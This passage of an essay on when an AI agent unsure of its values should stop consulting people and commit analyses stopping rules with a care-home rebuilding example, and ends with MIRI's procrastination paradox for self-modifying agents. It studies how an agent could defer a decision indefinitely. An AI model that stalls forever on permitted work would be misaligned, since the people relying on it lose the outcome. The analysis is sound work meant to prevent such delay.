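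A simple model in continuous time gives the best moment to stop. Say that the correct building is worth $S$ to the residents compared with staying where they are, and that the wrong one is worth $-S$, so choosing at random is worth nothing. The system's chance of being right starts at one half and rises towards a ceiling $m$, which may be less than 1 because some doubts never go away. If $\lambda$ is the rate of learning, the chance of being right at time $t$ is

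$$q(t) = \tfrac12 + \left(m-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

Let the value of acting decay at rate $r$, so that the same decision is worth $e^{-rt}$ times as much if the system makes it at time $t$. The expected value of committing then is

$$S\,(2q(t)-1)\,e^{-rt} = S\,(2m-1)\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)e^{-rt}$$

At the best time, the gain from a little more learning equals the loss from a little more decay. Setting the derivative to zero gives

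$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t} = r\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{r}\right)$$

The stakes $S$ and the ceiling $m$ cancel because each multiplies both the benefit of learning and the loss from delay. The best time to commit depends only on how fast the system learns and how fast the opportunity loses value.

If $\lambda$ is 0.2 per week, the system closes about 18% of the remaining gap each week. With a decay of 1% per week, it should commit after about 15 weeks, when it has learned 95% of what it could ever learn. With a decay of 5% per week, it should commit after 8 weeks, when it has learned 80%. These times depend only on the two rates, so they are the same for a garden shed and a hospital if the rates are the same.

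The model has no fixed penalty for asking. If it had one, raising the stakes would still lengthen deliberation, because the penalty would matter less and less, but the time would approach $t^*$ and never pass it. High stakes therefore justify asking many questions despite the penalty, but they don't justify unlimited delay when the thing at stake is losing value.

How far one can trust this result depends on what a guess is worth. If even the wrong building were better than the old one, waiting would delay a benefit the system could get by choosing at random. If the wrong building is worth 0, the correct one is worth $S$ and the ceiling is 1, the best time to commit is $(1/\lambda)\ln\big((\lambda+r)/2r\big)$, or zero if the system learns no faster than the value decays. $S$ still cancels out, but with a decay of 5% the wait falls from 8 weeks to less than 5.

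The opposite problem arises if the system has only losses to consider, as in the basic version of the example. If the losses of 0 and 100 were discounted over time, delay would reduce the harm from a mistake, and the system would do best to put the decision off indefinitely. A designer who adds a discount rate to an agent's objective to make it more decisive should check that the agent has something to gain by acting.

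The formula also fixes the stopping time in advance, while a real agent should decide when to stop based on what it learns. Lehrer and Wang allow for both discounting and adaptive stopping. They find that a more patient decision-maker, one who discounts the future less, waits at a wider range of credences and takes longer on average.

### When the agent doesn't know how much the choice matters

If 40 consultations in the care home split evenly, the system is as unsure as when it started, and under the theory, it should carry on as if it had never asked anyone. That seems wrong. Most people would start to suspect that the choice didn't matter much.

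*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows when this suspicion is justified. Its agent chooses between two options and incurs a constant cost per unit of time while learning about them. The agent in Wald's problem knows how far apart the options are and has to find out which is better, but this one starts with a separate estimate of each option's value, so it also has to learn how large the difference is. In this case, it should commit when the estimated difference reaches a threshold that falls toward zero over time.

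A small change to the care home example shows how this works. Suppose the system starts with a 50% chance that the buildings would suit the residents equally well, in which case neither choice loses anything and each answer is equally likely to favor either building. If the buildings do differ, everything is as before. Two opposing answers in a given order have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if there is no difference and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if there is one. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds that the choice matters by 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84.

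After a 20–20 split, the odds are 0.84²⁰, or about 0.03. The expected loss from picking a building at random has fallen to about 1.5, and another answer would reduce it by only 0.6, which is less than the answer costs. The system should therefore commit, even though both buildings are still equally likely to be the better one. In the original version, it should keep asking after the same 40 answers.

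Fudenberg and colleagues have no exact formula for their threshold, but they give an approximation that they found to be accurate in numerical tests. If the initial uncertainty and the noise are both set to 1 and each unit of time costs $c$, the estimated difference needed at time $t$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2c\,(1+t)^2}$$

With a cost of 0.05, the required difference falls from 0.4 at time 4 to 0.1 at time 9. This is partly because the agent's estimates become more precise. But the agent also settles for less evidence the longer it has been undecided, since the required gap between the accumulated signals for the two options falls from 2 to 1 over the same period.

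Gonçalves corrects the usual explanation of the fixed threshold by pointing out that the size of the loss needn't be certain. In the version where wrongly building flats loses 1,000 and wrongly building wards loses 100, the system doesn't know which loss it is risking, yet its thresholds stay constant. They do so because there are only two possible situations, and the options aren't nearly equal in either.

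An agent with a falling threshold is less accurate on average in its slow decisions than in its quick ones, and it expects to be. Slow decisions tend to be those where the options are close, so mistakes are more frequent but less serious. The lower accuracy is therefore not a reason to stop sooner or later than the rule recommends. Evidence from people fits this link between slower decisions and lower accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues point to laboratory experiments in which slower choices are less likely to be the ones people usually make, and *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of chess players, finds that move quality decreases with time spent.

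These patterns can't prove that anyone is stopping optimally. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that any finite threshold, whether it rises, falls or does both, would be optimal for some pattern of losses from delay over time. Someone who sees an AI become less demanding as it deliberates therefore can't tell whether its rule is a good one without also knowing how much was lost with each further question or week of delay.

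The harder problem for value interpretations is deciding what a long tie means. The falling threshold is right if evenly divided answers show that the options are nearly equal. But the answers would also split 20–20 if half the residents badly wanted a nurse nearby and the other half badly wanted their own front doors, and then either building would be a serious loss to half the home. A system that only counted answers would conclude that the choice hardly mattered. To distinguish indifference from disagreement, it would have to ask the residents how much they would mind living in the other building.

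## Can an agent stop once further answers teach it little?

The care home's recursive equation is easy to solve because the history of consultations reduces to one number, the lead. Most problems don't reduce like this. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the textbook that proves the threshold result, notes that with 20 observations and ten possible results for each, working backwards through every history is already too much for a computer. Designers therefore often want a rule that considers only the next answer.

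An agent could stop when the next answer would teach it little, or when the next answer would improve its decision too little to outweigh the burden of getting it. These two rules are easy to confuse, but in the care home, the agent can have to stop under one and continue under the other after a single consultation.

### Bits and losses

*Expected information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured in bits, whether or not it affects the decision. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If $X$ is the correct reading and $Y$ is the next answer, the gain is

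$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the system is about what the resident will answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the correct reading, so it measures the noise in the answer. Before the first consultation, either answer is equally likely, which makes the first term 1 bit. An answer that is right 70% of the time contains 0.881 bits of noise, so the expected gain is 0.119 bits. After one answer for A, the system expects the next to agree with probability 0.58. The first term falls to 0.981, and the gain falls to 0.100.

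The table compares this with the one-step value, which is the expected reduction in loss from exactly one more answer, before subtracting the penalty of 1 for that answer.

| Lead | Credence | Expected information gain (bits) | One-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.007 | 0 |

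The second answer would give the system almost as much information as the first, but its one-step value is zero. One-step look-ahead therefore stops after one consultation, and its total expected loss is 31, compared with 12.6 for the optimal rule.

Information gain has the opposite weakness, because it can lead the agent to seek information that could never affect its decision. Suppose reading A has two versions, one where ease is mainly warmth and one where it is mainly quiet, and the wards would suit both equally well. If the system thought the two versions equally likely, a question that settled which was right would provide a full bit, over eight times as much as the first consultation, but the answer would not improve the decision, however far ahead the system looked.

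To use information gain as a stopping rule, a designer also has to decide how many bits justify a consultation. Perfect information in the care home removes one bit and is worth 50, so one possible conversion rate is 50 per bit. A consultation would then have to provide at least 0.02 bits. According to the table, the system would stop at a lead of four, which is optimal. When a wrong building loses 1,000 or 10,000, the same conversion gives leads of seven and ten, which are also optimal.

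Information gain works as a substitute here only because the example is symmetric. When wrongly building flats is ten times as bad as wrongly building wards, the best thresholds for the two buildings differ. The information gain at a given lead is the same whichever reading is ahead, so no single value per bit can produce both thresholds. The conversion can also fail when the stakes are low. If either error loses only 10, the conversion requires 0.2 bits per consultation, so the system never asks, even though the first answer would be worth 2 and asking for it would lose 1.

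### When a little information is worth nothing

The zeros in the table are an extreme case of a general pattern. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. As a signal's quality rises from nothing, its value starts out flat and climbs only later.

Suppose the company could build any mixture of wards and flats, and the loss were 100 times the square of the distance from the correct design, with wards at 0 and flats at 1. With equal credence in each, the system would choose the midpoint, for an expected loss of 25. An answer with accuracy $0.5 + x$ would lower this by $100x^2$, so an accuracy of 0.51 lowers it by 0.01 and an accuracy of 0.6 lowers it by 1. Ten times the advantage over guessing reduces the loss a hundred times as much, because a weak answer moves the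 design only slightly, and the midpoint was already close to the best design for the updated credence.

In the original example, the system has to choose one of two buildings. After one answer for A, its credence in A is 0.7, and a second answer is worth nothing unless its accuracy is above 0.7. A second answer would be worth 10 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 20 at 0.9. This threshold does not apply before the first consultation, because the system is exactly indifferent between the buildings and even slight evidence can decide the choice. At that point, an answer with an accuracy of 0.51 is worth 1.

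When each answer is weak, an agent can go wrong by valuing answers one at a time, because each may not be worth getting alone even though a batch of them would be.

### Looking further ahead

At a credence of 0.7, two further answers together reduce the expected loss by 8.4. Asking for them adds back at most 2, and only 1.42 on average, because the system can stop if the first answer agrees with what it already believes. So a system that looks two answers ahead would keep asking where one-step look-ahead stops.

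In general, a k-step look-ahead rule works out the best plan that uses at most k more observations. If that plan begins by stopping, the agent stops. Otherwise it makes one observation and looks k steps ahead again. These are the results for the care home:

| Answers looked ahead | Lead at which the system commits | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.0 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 | 13.7 |
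| 8 or more | 4 | 12.6 |

Looking three steps ahead removes most of the avoidable loss, but the system has to look eight steps ahead to determine that it should continue at a lead of three. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes one-step rules as reasonably good and two- and three-step rules as often quite good. The care home results fit that description, except for the first row.

The chapter also points out that these rules can make the agent stop too early but never too late. If looking k steps ahead shows that the agent should continue, then continuing is optimal, because at least one plan that continues is at least as good as stopping. The agent can therefore start by looking one step ahead, which takes the least computation, and look two steps ahead, then three, only when the shorter look-ahead favors stopping.

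Another method is to check whether any fixed number of further observations would reduce the expected loss by more than the observations add to it. In the care home, at a lead of two, five more answers would reduce the expected loss by 5.6 and add 5, so the system continues. At a lead of three, no fixed number is worthwhile, and the system commits with a total expected loss of 13.7. This method does as well as looking seven steps ahead and requires less calculation.

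An agent can stop too early even if it looks more than one step ahead. The chapter considers an agent estimating the rate of a rare event, which it expects about once in a hundred periods. The loss is the squared error of the estimate, and each observation adds one millionth to the loss. One-step look-ahead, two-step look-ahead and the fixed-number method would all have the agent stop before observing anything. But if the agent considers observing one period and then either stopping or continuing to the forty-first, it finds the first observation worthwhile. An event in that period would leave it less certain about the rate, which would make a longer investigation worthwhile.

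### The monotone case

One-step look-ahead is optimal for some stopping problems, under a condition that Chow and Robbins introduced in 1961. A problem is *monotone* if, once one-step look-ahead favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes. The chapter proves that one-step look-ahead is optimal for any monotone problem with a last possible stage. The proof works backwards. At the stage before the last, looking one step ahead covers everything that remains. If stopping is best there, the value of reaching that stage is the value of stopping at it, so the same comparison is correct one stage earlier, and so on back to the present.

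Setting the thermostat in the care home could be a monotone problem. Suppose the system is estimating the residents' preferred temperature, its uncertainty has a variance of 4, each answer has normally distributed noise with a variance of 4, and the loss is the squared error. After $n$ answers the expected loss is $4/(n+1)$, regardless of what the answers were. Successive answers reduce it by 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.2. If asking for each answer adds a loss of 0.25, the system should stop after three, because the fourth would reduce the expected squared error by only 0.2 and later ones by even less.

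The rebuilding decision violates the condition. At a lead of one, one-step look-ahead favours building. But if the system asked once more and the resident disagreed, the lead would return to zero, where one-step look-ahead favours asking because the next answer would be worth 20. An answer can therefore make later answers more valuable, which one-step look-ahead does not take into account.

Monotonicity is sufficient for one-step look-ahead to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. For example, when an error in the care home loses only 10, the problem still isn't monotone. Stopping after one answer is nevertheless best, because a return to zero is no longer worth the second consultation.

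If the agent could continue forever, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that a long but finite version of the problem approximates the infinite one. One of the chapter's counterexamples resembles a debt of slightly less than 1 that roughly doubles each round until a coin toss cancels it. Waiting one round gives an even chance of owing nothing and an even chance of owing about twice as much, which is slightly worse on average than paying now. This is true in every round, so one-step look-ahead always favours paying at once. But an agent that kept waiting would eventually owe nothing. The example requires the agent to bear unlimited debt while it waits, which real agents can't do.

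### Where to put the cutoff

If a designer uses information gain to decide when the agent should stop, the agent needs a cutoff above zero, because noisy answers almost always leave something to learn. In the care home, the expected gain is 0.007 bits at a lead of five and about 0.0001 at a lead of ten. Each further step in the lead multiplies the gain by roughly 3/7. The gain approaches zero but never reaches it, because no finite number of answers can raise the credence to exactly 1.

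The cutoff also depends on how well the agent can measure its own uncertainty. Language models' stated probabilities are often too high or too low, so a gain calculated from them will be wrong too. *Conformal Information Pursuit* (2025) instead measures uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a list of possible answers calibrated on past cases to contain the correct one with, say, 90% probability. A longer list means more uncertainty, so a designer can have the agent stop once the list shrinks to a chosen length. In the care home, if the system listed enough readings to cover 90% of its credence, both would stay on the list until one led by three. The designer still has to choose the percentage, which should depend on how bad an error would be.

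Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, instead derive the cutoff from the cost of each question. Their robots learn how a person wants them to move by showing two motions and asking which is better. They assume that the person scores a motion by a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, so the robot only has to learn the weights, $\omega$. If $q$ is the person's answer to question $Q$ and $c(Q)$ is the question's cost, the robot looks for the question that maximises

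$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$$

Their theorem states that the robot should stop if and only if the best available question has a negative score. This rule looks one question ahead and measures the value of an answer in bits. The care home system stops immediately when it uses decision value, but this rule avoids that because an answer can be informative even when it can't change the choice by itself.

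Information gain also discourages questions that the person can't answer. An earlier method, volume removal, favours questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict. A robot using it might ask whether someone prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and a choice between two identical motions gets the method's highest possible score. The same choice scores zero on information gain because the answer would be pure noise. People in a user study with two simulated tasks and a physical robot rated the information-gain questions as easier.

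### Is the stopping theorem correct?

The proof relies on the submodularity of information, which here means that several answers together provide no more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If the answer to even the best question available now would provide too little information to justify asking it, then the answers to any ten questions must provide too little to justify asking all ten. This argument works for a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance, but a robot that asks questions one at a time can decide after each answer whether to continue.

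In the care home example, suppose A leads by four and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.02 bits. The next answer has an expected gain of 0.015 bits, so the theorem implies that the system should stop. But the system could instead ask the resident, then a second person, then a third, stopping as soon as one of them agrees. On average this plan uses 1.42 consultations, for a total penalty of 0.028 bits, and gains 0.032 bits. By the theorem's own measure, this is better than stopping, because disagreement makes the system less certain and its next question more informative.

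The theorem is therefore right that the robot should continue when the best question has a positive score. A negative score rules out every plan with a fixed list of questions, but not every adaptive plan. The difference in this example is only 0.004 bits, so the rule may still be a good approximation.

An adaptive version of the argument would need adaptive submodularity, which means that a question can't become more informative on average as answers come in. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing the most informative question at each turn provably does nearly as well as the best sequence of questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, no longer claim this and acknowledge that information gain is submodular but not adaptively submodular. They keep the stopping theorem with essentially the same proof.

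Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a driving task, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, a robot arm and an abstract control problem. Each question carried a penalty, which was smaller if the two motions differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. The researchers used 100 simulated users to set the base penalty so that the rule would stop at about the point where the robot's estimates levelled off. When they tested the rule on 100 new simulated users, it stopped near the point where total information minus total penalty was highest in all four settings.

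This is useful evidence that a cost set on one group can carry over to another. But the stopping test scored the rule on the same quantity the rule maximises, and no real person took part. The experiment doesn't show that the extra questions improved the robot's final behaviour enough to justify asking them. The robot might ask many questions to refine a weight that doesn't affect which motion is best, as the care home system might with warmth and quiet.

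### Planning the questions and the stopping point together

An agent usually has to choose what to ask as well as when to stop. The care home system might have a choice between a short conversation and a week's trial of a model flat, and the value of continuing would depend on which it chose. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, plan what to ask and when to stop together. They prove that, for any way of choosing experiments, the agent should stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of running the next experiment and then acting optimally. This adds the choice of experiment to the care home's recursive comparison. The reward is the information gained about an unknown quantity, minus the cost of the experiments.

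For larger problems, Cheng and Huan train one neural network to choose experiments and another to estimate the value of continuing. Early in training, the first network chooses poor experiments, so the second can learn that continuing is worth little. The agent then stops early and never reaches the later experiments that could have corrected this estimate. To prevent this, Cheng and Huan override most of the agent's decisions to stop when training begins, then gradually allow more of them.

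The simplest test has an exact solution. The agent estimates a single number from noisy measurements, using the most informative setting available for each one. The table gives the best expected reward for different numbers of experiments, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Cost per experiment | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
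| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

If experiments carry no penalty, the agent should use all of them. With a penalty of 0.25 per experiment it should stop after two, and with 0.5 it should stop after one. The trained system learned the correct stopping point at a penalty of 0.5. At 0.25 it came close to the best reward, although without the gradual training it often stopped too early. As the table shows, stopping one experiment too early or too late at 0.25 lowers the reward by less than 0.1.

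This test can't show an advantage over one-step look-ahead, because the problem is monotone. The second experiment adds 0.344, the third 0.202 and the fourth 0.143, whatever the agent has observed. With a penalty of 0.25 per experiment, an agent looking one step ahead would make the optimal choice, running the second experiment and skipping the third. Planning matters more in another of Cheng and Huan's tests, where a mobile sensor searches for the source of a pollutant. Each move determines where the sensor can go next, so a move that reveals little may still be worthwhile. They report that gradual training helped most in that test.

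Cheng and Huan also criticise threshold rules for ignoring the value of future experiments, and illustrate this with three sample runs under a rule that stops the agent once its accumulated reward reaches 1.8. In one run it stops after the first experiment and misses higher rewards at the second and third. In another it never reaches 1.8 and continues past its best point. In the third it stops near the maximum, but only by luck. These runs are a limited comparison, since even an optimal rule must be applied without knowing how a particular run will turn out. Cheng and Huan also report that simple thresholds stop too early and do worse than their method when experiments are free, but then any rule that ever stops early will do worse.

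Their criticism doesn't apply to the care home's threshold of 0.967. That number comes from solving the recursive equation, so it includes the value of every answer the system might still get. A designer who chose 0.95 because it sounded cautious would get the same lead of four by coincidence. If a wrong building lost 1,000, the system should wait for a lead of seven, but a threshold of 0.95 would still stop it at four.

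## Can an agent that always expects more clarity wait forever?

The care home system stops at a credence of 0.967 because each consultation subtracts 1. If asking and waiting were free, it would seem to have an argument for never committing:

1. Tomorrow I will know more about what my values require.
2. Choosing with more knowledge is at least as good as choosing with less, and usually better.
3. So I should wait until tomorrow.
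4. All of this will still be true tomorrow.

The agent therefore waits again each day. In the care home, the system would keep interviewing residents while the building decayed.

Premise 2 is Good's theorem, which compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. But by premise 4 the agent won't choose tomorrow either, so it rejects today's choice in favour of a plan it will never carry out. This can happen because no day is the best one to stop, even if the agent has every fact right, or because the agent wrongly trusts its later self to act.

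### When there is no best time to commit

Suppose that committing after $n$ steps is worth $1 - 1/n$ and never committing is worth 0. Committing after two steps is worth 0.5, after ten steps 0.9, and after a hundred 0.99. Waiting one more step is always worth more, so there is no best step at which to commit. An agent using one-step look-ahead therefore never commits and gets 0, even though every comparison it makes is correct.

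The care home case has the same form if consultations carry no penalty and delay does no harm. Every threshold is then worse than the next one up. Raising the required lead from five to six, for example, lowers the expected loss from 1.4 to 0.6. A system that keeps raising its threshold never builds anything.

An agent won't necessarily wait forever just because waiting is free. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a game in which a player watches free, repeated tosses of a fair coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads so far. A player who gets heads on the first toss should stop, because the proportion is already 1 and can't go higher. A player who never stops receives 1/2, the long-run proportion of heads. Chow and Robbins found a rule for this game with an expected payoff above 0.79.

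The two cases differ in what happens to an agent that never stops. In the coin game, stopping very late pays about 1/2 and never stopping pays 1/2 as well. In the other case, stopping very late pays almost 1 and never stopping pays 0, so the payoff drops suddenly at infinity. The textbook's existence theorem rules out such drops. Let $Y_n$ be the payoff for stopping after $n$ observations and $Y_\infty$ the payoff for never stopping. An optimal rule exists if

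$$E\Big[\sup_n Y_n\Big] < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \limsup_{n\to\infty} Y_n \le Y_\infty \ \text{ with probability one.}$$

Under the first condition, even someone who could foresee all the payoffs and take the highest would have a finite expected payoff. Under the second, the payoffs for stopping later and later do not stay above the payoff for never stopping. The payoff $1 - 1/n$ meets the first condition but not the second.

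*Applications. Markov Models* checks both conditions for a choice between two hypotheses where each observation adds a fixed loss, as in the basic care home example. The total loss can't fall below zero, which satisfies the first condition. The loss from consulting grows without limit, which matches the infinite loss for never stopping and satisfies the second. Because both conditions hold, an optimal rule exists.

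An optimal rule can still involve waiting forever. The same chapter considers the holder of an option to buy shares at a fixed price, when the market price tends to fall. The holder should buy and resell once the profit reaches a certain level, which may never happen. Never using the option pays 0, so a holder who waits forever has made no mistake. The care home system would be in a similar position if the old building were good enough to keep indefinitely.

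### Costs, discounting and settling for nearly the best

Even a tiny cost per step can create a best stopping point. *Applications. Markov Models* works this out for a homeowner who receives offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and loses $c$ by waiting for each one. If $c$ is at most 1/2, the homeowner should accept the first offer of at least

$$1-\sqrt{2c}$$

With a cost of 0.005, the homeowner should hold out for an offer of at least 0.9, which takes ten offers on average. With a cost of 0.00005, the minimum rises to 0.99 and the average wait to a hundred offers. If the cost is 0, the homeowner should never accept an offer, because a higher one will eventually arrive.

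Discounting can have the same effect. If each step multiplies the payoff $1 - 1/n$ by 0.99, the payoff for stopping late falls towards 0, so in the limit it no longer exceeds the payoff for never stopping. The agent does equally well by stopping at step 10 or step 11, and both give the highest payoff, about 0.814. With a factor of 0.999, the agent should wait until step 32, for a payoff of about 0.938.

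A risk of losing everything works like a discount. The chapter's example is a burglar who must decide when to retire and who forfeits all his earnings if the police catch him. If each burglary brings in 1 unit and he has a 99% chance of getting away with it, he should retire once he has 99 units.

Discounting restores a best time to commit only if the discount is larger than the gain from waiting. If the payoff grows by 2% per step and the discount is 1% per step, the agent still does better at every step by waiting one more.

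A designer can instead tell the agent to accept nearly the best result. With payoffs of $1 - 1/n$, no step reaches the upper limit of 1, but step 100 comes within 0.01 of it. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 should stop there, since waiting longer could never add more than that. The agent has to consider everything that waiting could still add. If it looked only at the next step, it would stop at step 10, where the next step adds less than 0.01 but later steps could add almost 0.1 in total.

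In the care home with free consultations, a tolerance of 1 unit of expected loss would let the system build at a lead of six, after about 15 consultations on average. This method fails when the possible payoff grows without limit, because no finite payoff is then close to the best. The tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary, so a designer who chooses one is in effect deciding how much delay matters. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the first agent wait ten times as long, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either figure.

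### Why a fixed cost limits the wait

If every step costs at least $c$, the expected number of steps under an optimal rule can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by $c$. Let $N$ be the number of steps the agent takes before committing. Then

$$\max_a EU(a) \;\le\; E[U(\text{final choice})] - c\,E[N]$$

$$E[U(\text{final choice})] - c\,E[N] \;\le\; E\big[\max_a U(a)\big] - c\,E[N]$$

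The first line holds because the agent could have committed at once, so an optimal plan must do at least as well as that. The second holds because no final choice can beat the one the agent would make if it knew the correct interpretation. Putting the two together and rearranging gives

$$E[N] \;\le\; \frac{E[\max_a U(a)] - \max_a EU(a)}{c}$$

The numerator is the value of perfect information. In the care home, that value is 50 and each consultation subtracts 1, so the system should expect to hold at most 50 consultations.

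Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, give this bound for thinking as well as asking. They study programs that simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one, as a Go program does before it moves. Each simulation lowers the program's total score, so the program must decide when to stop simulating and act. They note that any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has a value of minus infinity, so an optimal policy stops with probability one.

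The argument for endless deferral therefore fails at premise 2 when the agent loses a fixed amount at each step. The agent may well know more every day, but all the knowledge it could ever gain is worth at most 50, and repeated losses of 1 eventually add up to more than that.

The bound is loose, since the optimal rule in the care home needs only 9.3 consultations on average. But the system can recalculate the bound as evidence comes in. At a lead of three, the expected loss from committing is 7.3, so the system should expect to hold at most 7.3 more consultations.

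The bound also limits only the average. The lead can keep returning to zero, and a system following the optimal rule then keeps consulting. About 5% of runs take more than 20 consultations. About one in 2,800 takes more than 50, and in those runs the system loses more by consulting than perfect information was worth on the first day. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to refute the intuition that an optimal agent should never spend more on deciding than the decision is worth.

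Some problems do have a maximum number of simulations worth running. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an action with a known probability of success, $\lambda$, and one whose probability could equally be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ simulations of the second action, one more is worth at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, because one more result hardly changes an estimate already based on many. If success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts $c$ from the payoff, the optimal policy therefore never runs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, which is 22 when $c$ is 0.01. The care home case has no such maximum because a disagreement always divides the odds by 7/3, however many answers came before it.

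An agent with a bad stopping rule could still consult forever. One that required a credence of exactly 1 would do so whatever the penalty, and so would one that always overestimated the value of the next answer, for instance by expecting every answer to reduce its loss by 2. An agent with accurate forecasts can't expect more total improvement than perfect information would bring. An agent that has repeatedly predicted large improvements without getting them may have been unlucky, but it has good reason to suspect its forecasts.

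### What breaks the bound

The bound depends on each step having a minimum penalty. Suppose the first consultation in the care home subtracts 1 and each later one subtracts half as much as the one before. Even infinitely many consultations would then subtract only 2 in total. In a typical run, each answer reduces the expected loss from committing by about 29%, while the total penalty still to come halves. The system therefore usually keeps judging another answer worthwhile and never builds.

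A shrinking penalty doesn't always have this effect. If the penalty for the $n$th consultation were $1/n$, the expected loss would eventually fall below the next penalty and the system would stop. Talking to residents is unlikely to become effortless, but the penalty for computation might fall sharply while an agent is thinking, and Hay and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed penalty is a simplification. If delay itself does harm at a steady rate, the bound applies even when asking questions carries no penalty.

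The proof also assumes that the best possible final payoff doesn't depend on when the agent commits. Suppose the care home's building fund earns enough interest to make the building better by 2 units each week, while each week's delay subtracts 1. Each week of waiting then improves the final result by a net 1 unit. But a system that always waits never gets the improvement and loses 1 unit a week forever.

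When stakes keep growing, an agent can end up with nothing even if it does stop. *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, which accompanies the stopping textbook, discusses a game in which one-step look-ahead continues after every success, stops at the first failure and always receives 0. A coin-tossing game would work this way if it paid $2^n - 1$ for stopping after $n$ heads in a row, and 0 once a tail came up. After two heads the player has 3, and one more toss has an expected payoff of 3.5. Another toss looks better after any number of heads, so the player continues until a tail comes up. The game violates the first condition for an optimal rule, because someone who could foresee the tosses and stop just before the first tail would have an infinite expected payoff.

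New interpretations can also break the bound, because an agent calculates the value of perfect information using only the interpretations it has thought of. This is the most serious case for an agent unsure of its values. Suppose the system is about to build wards, with felt ease leading by four, when a resident mentions that she was most comfortable when she was useful to other people. If the system treats this as a third interpretation and gives it the same credence as felt ease, the expected loss returns to 50 and the bound starts again from that value.

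The effect of new readings depends on how often they appear. Suppose each consultation has a one in ten chance of revealing one, which resets the system to equal credence in its favourite reading and the new one. If the system still requires a lead of four, it will need about 13 consultations on average instead of 9.3. If the chance is one in two, it will need about 100, and would have done better to guess on the first day. Even then it will stop eventually, because at some point several answers in a row will agree without anyone suggesting a new reading. It would wait forever only if discoveries became more frequent, or if it insisted on waiting until no more were possible.

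An agent can prepare for readings it hasn't thought of by reserving some credence for them. Finding a new reading is then one of the results it has already allowed for, so the bound applies again. If no building can lose more than 100, perfect information can't be worth more than 100, so the system should expect at most 100 consultations, however many readings there are. It is hard to decide how much credence to reserve and how well each building would suit a reading that nobody has described. A designer can only estimate these, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the list of readings is complete.

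### The button that nobody presses

While studying AI systems that rewrite themselves, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found another way an agent can delay forever. The underlying problem is that the original agent has to reason reliably about its future versions, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents as one part of keeping such systems aligned with human interests. The agent can't do this by predicting each of their actions. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not predict its moves but had good grounds for believing it was trying to win. *Vingean reflection* uses that example and gives the corresponding rule that formal models should make only general claims about a successor's actions, such as "whatever it does, it will have proved that this achieves the goal".

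The procrastination paradox shows how such general trust can go wrong. Imagine an endless series of agents, each of which builds the next. They share the goal that somebody should press a button at some point, and they don't care when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. The first agent reasons as follows:

1. My successor will either press the button or leave it.
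2. If it presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If it leaves the button, it must have proved that a later agent will press it.
4. My successor's proofs are sound, so whatever it proves is true, and a later agent will press the button.
5. Either way, somebody will press the button after my turn, so I can leave it.

Every later agent can reason in the same way, so nobody presses the button, and each of them has proved something false.

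Step 4 is the faulty one, but researchers had a reason for wanting it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the Löb problem: roughly speaking, mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. An agent that insists on proving its successor's reasoning sound therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and over many generations its successors would have to trust less and less mathematics. An infinite chain of theories seems to avoid the problem, because each theory proves that the next one is sound and none has to prove its own soundness.

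Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains. If every theory in the chain includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the counting numbers, then none of the theories can be true of the ordinary counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theories have only nonstandard models, which means that any set of objects that makes everything in one of them true also contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

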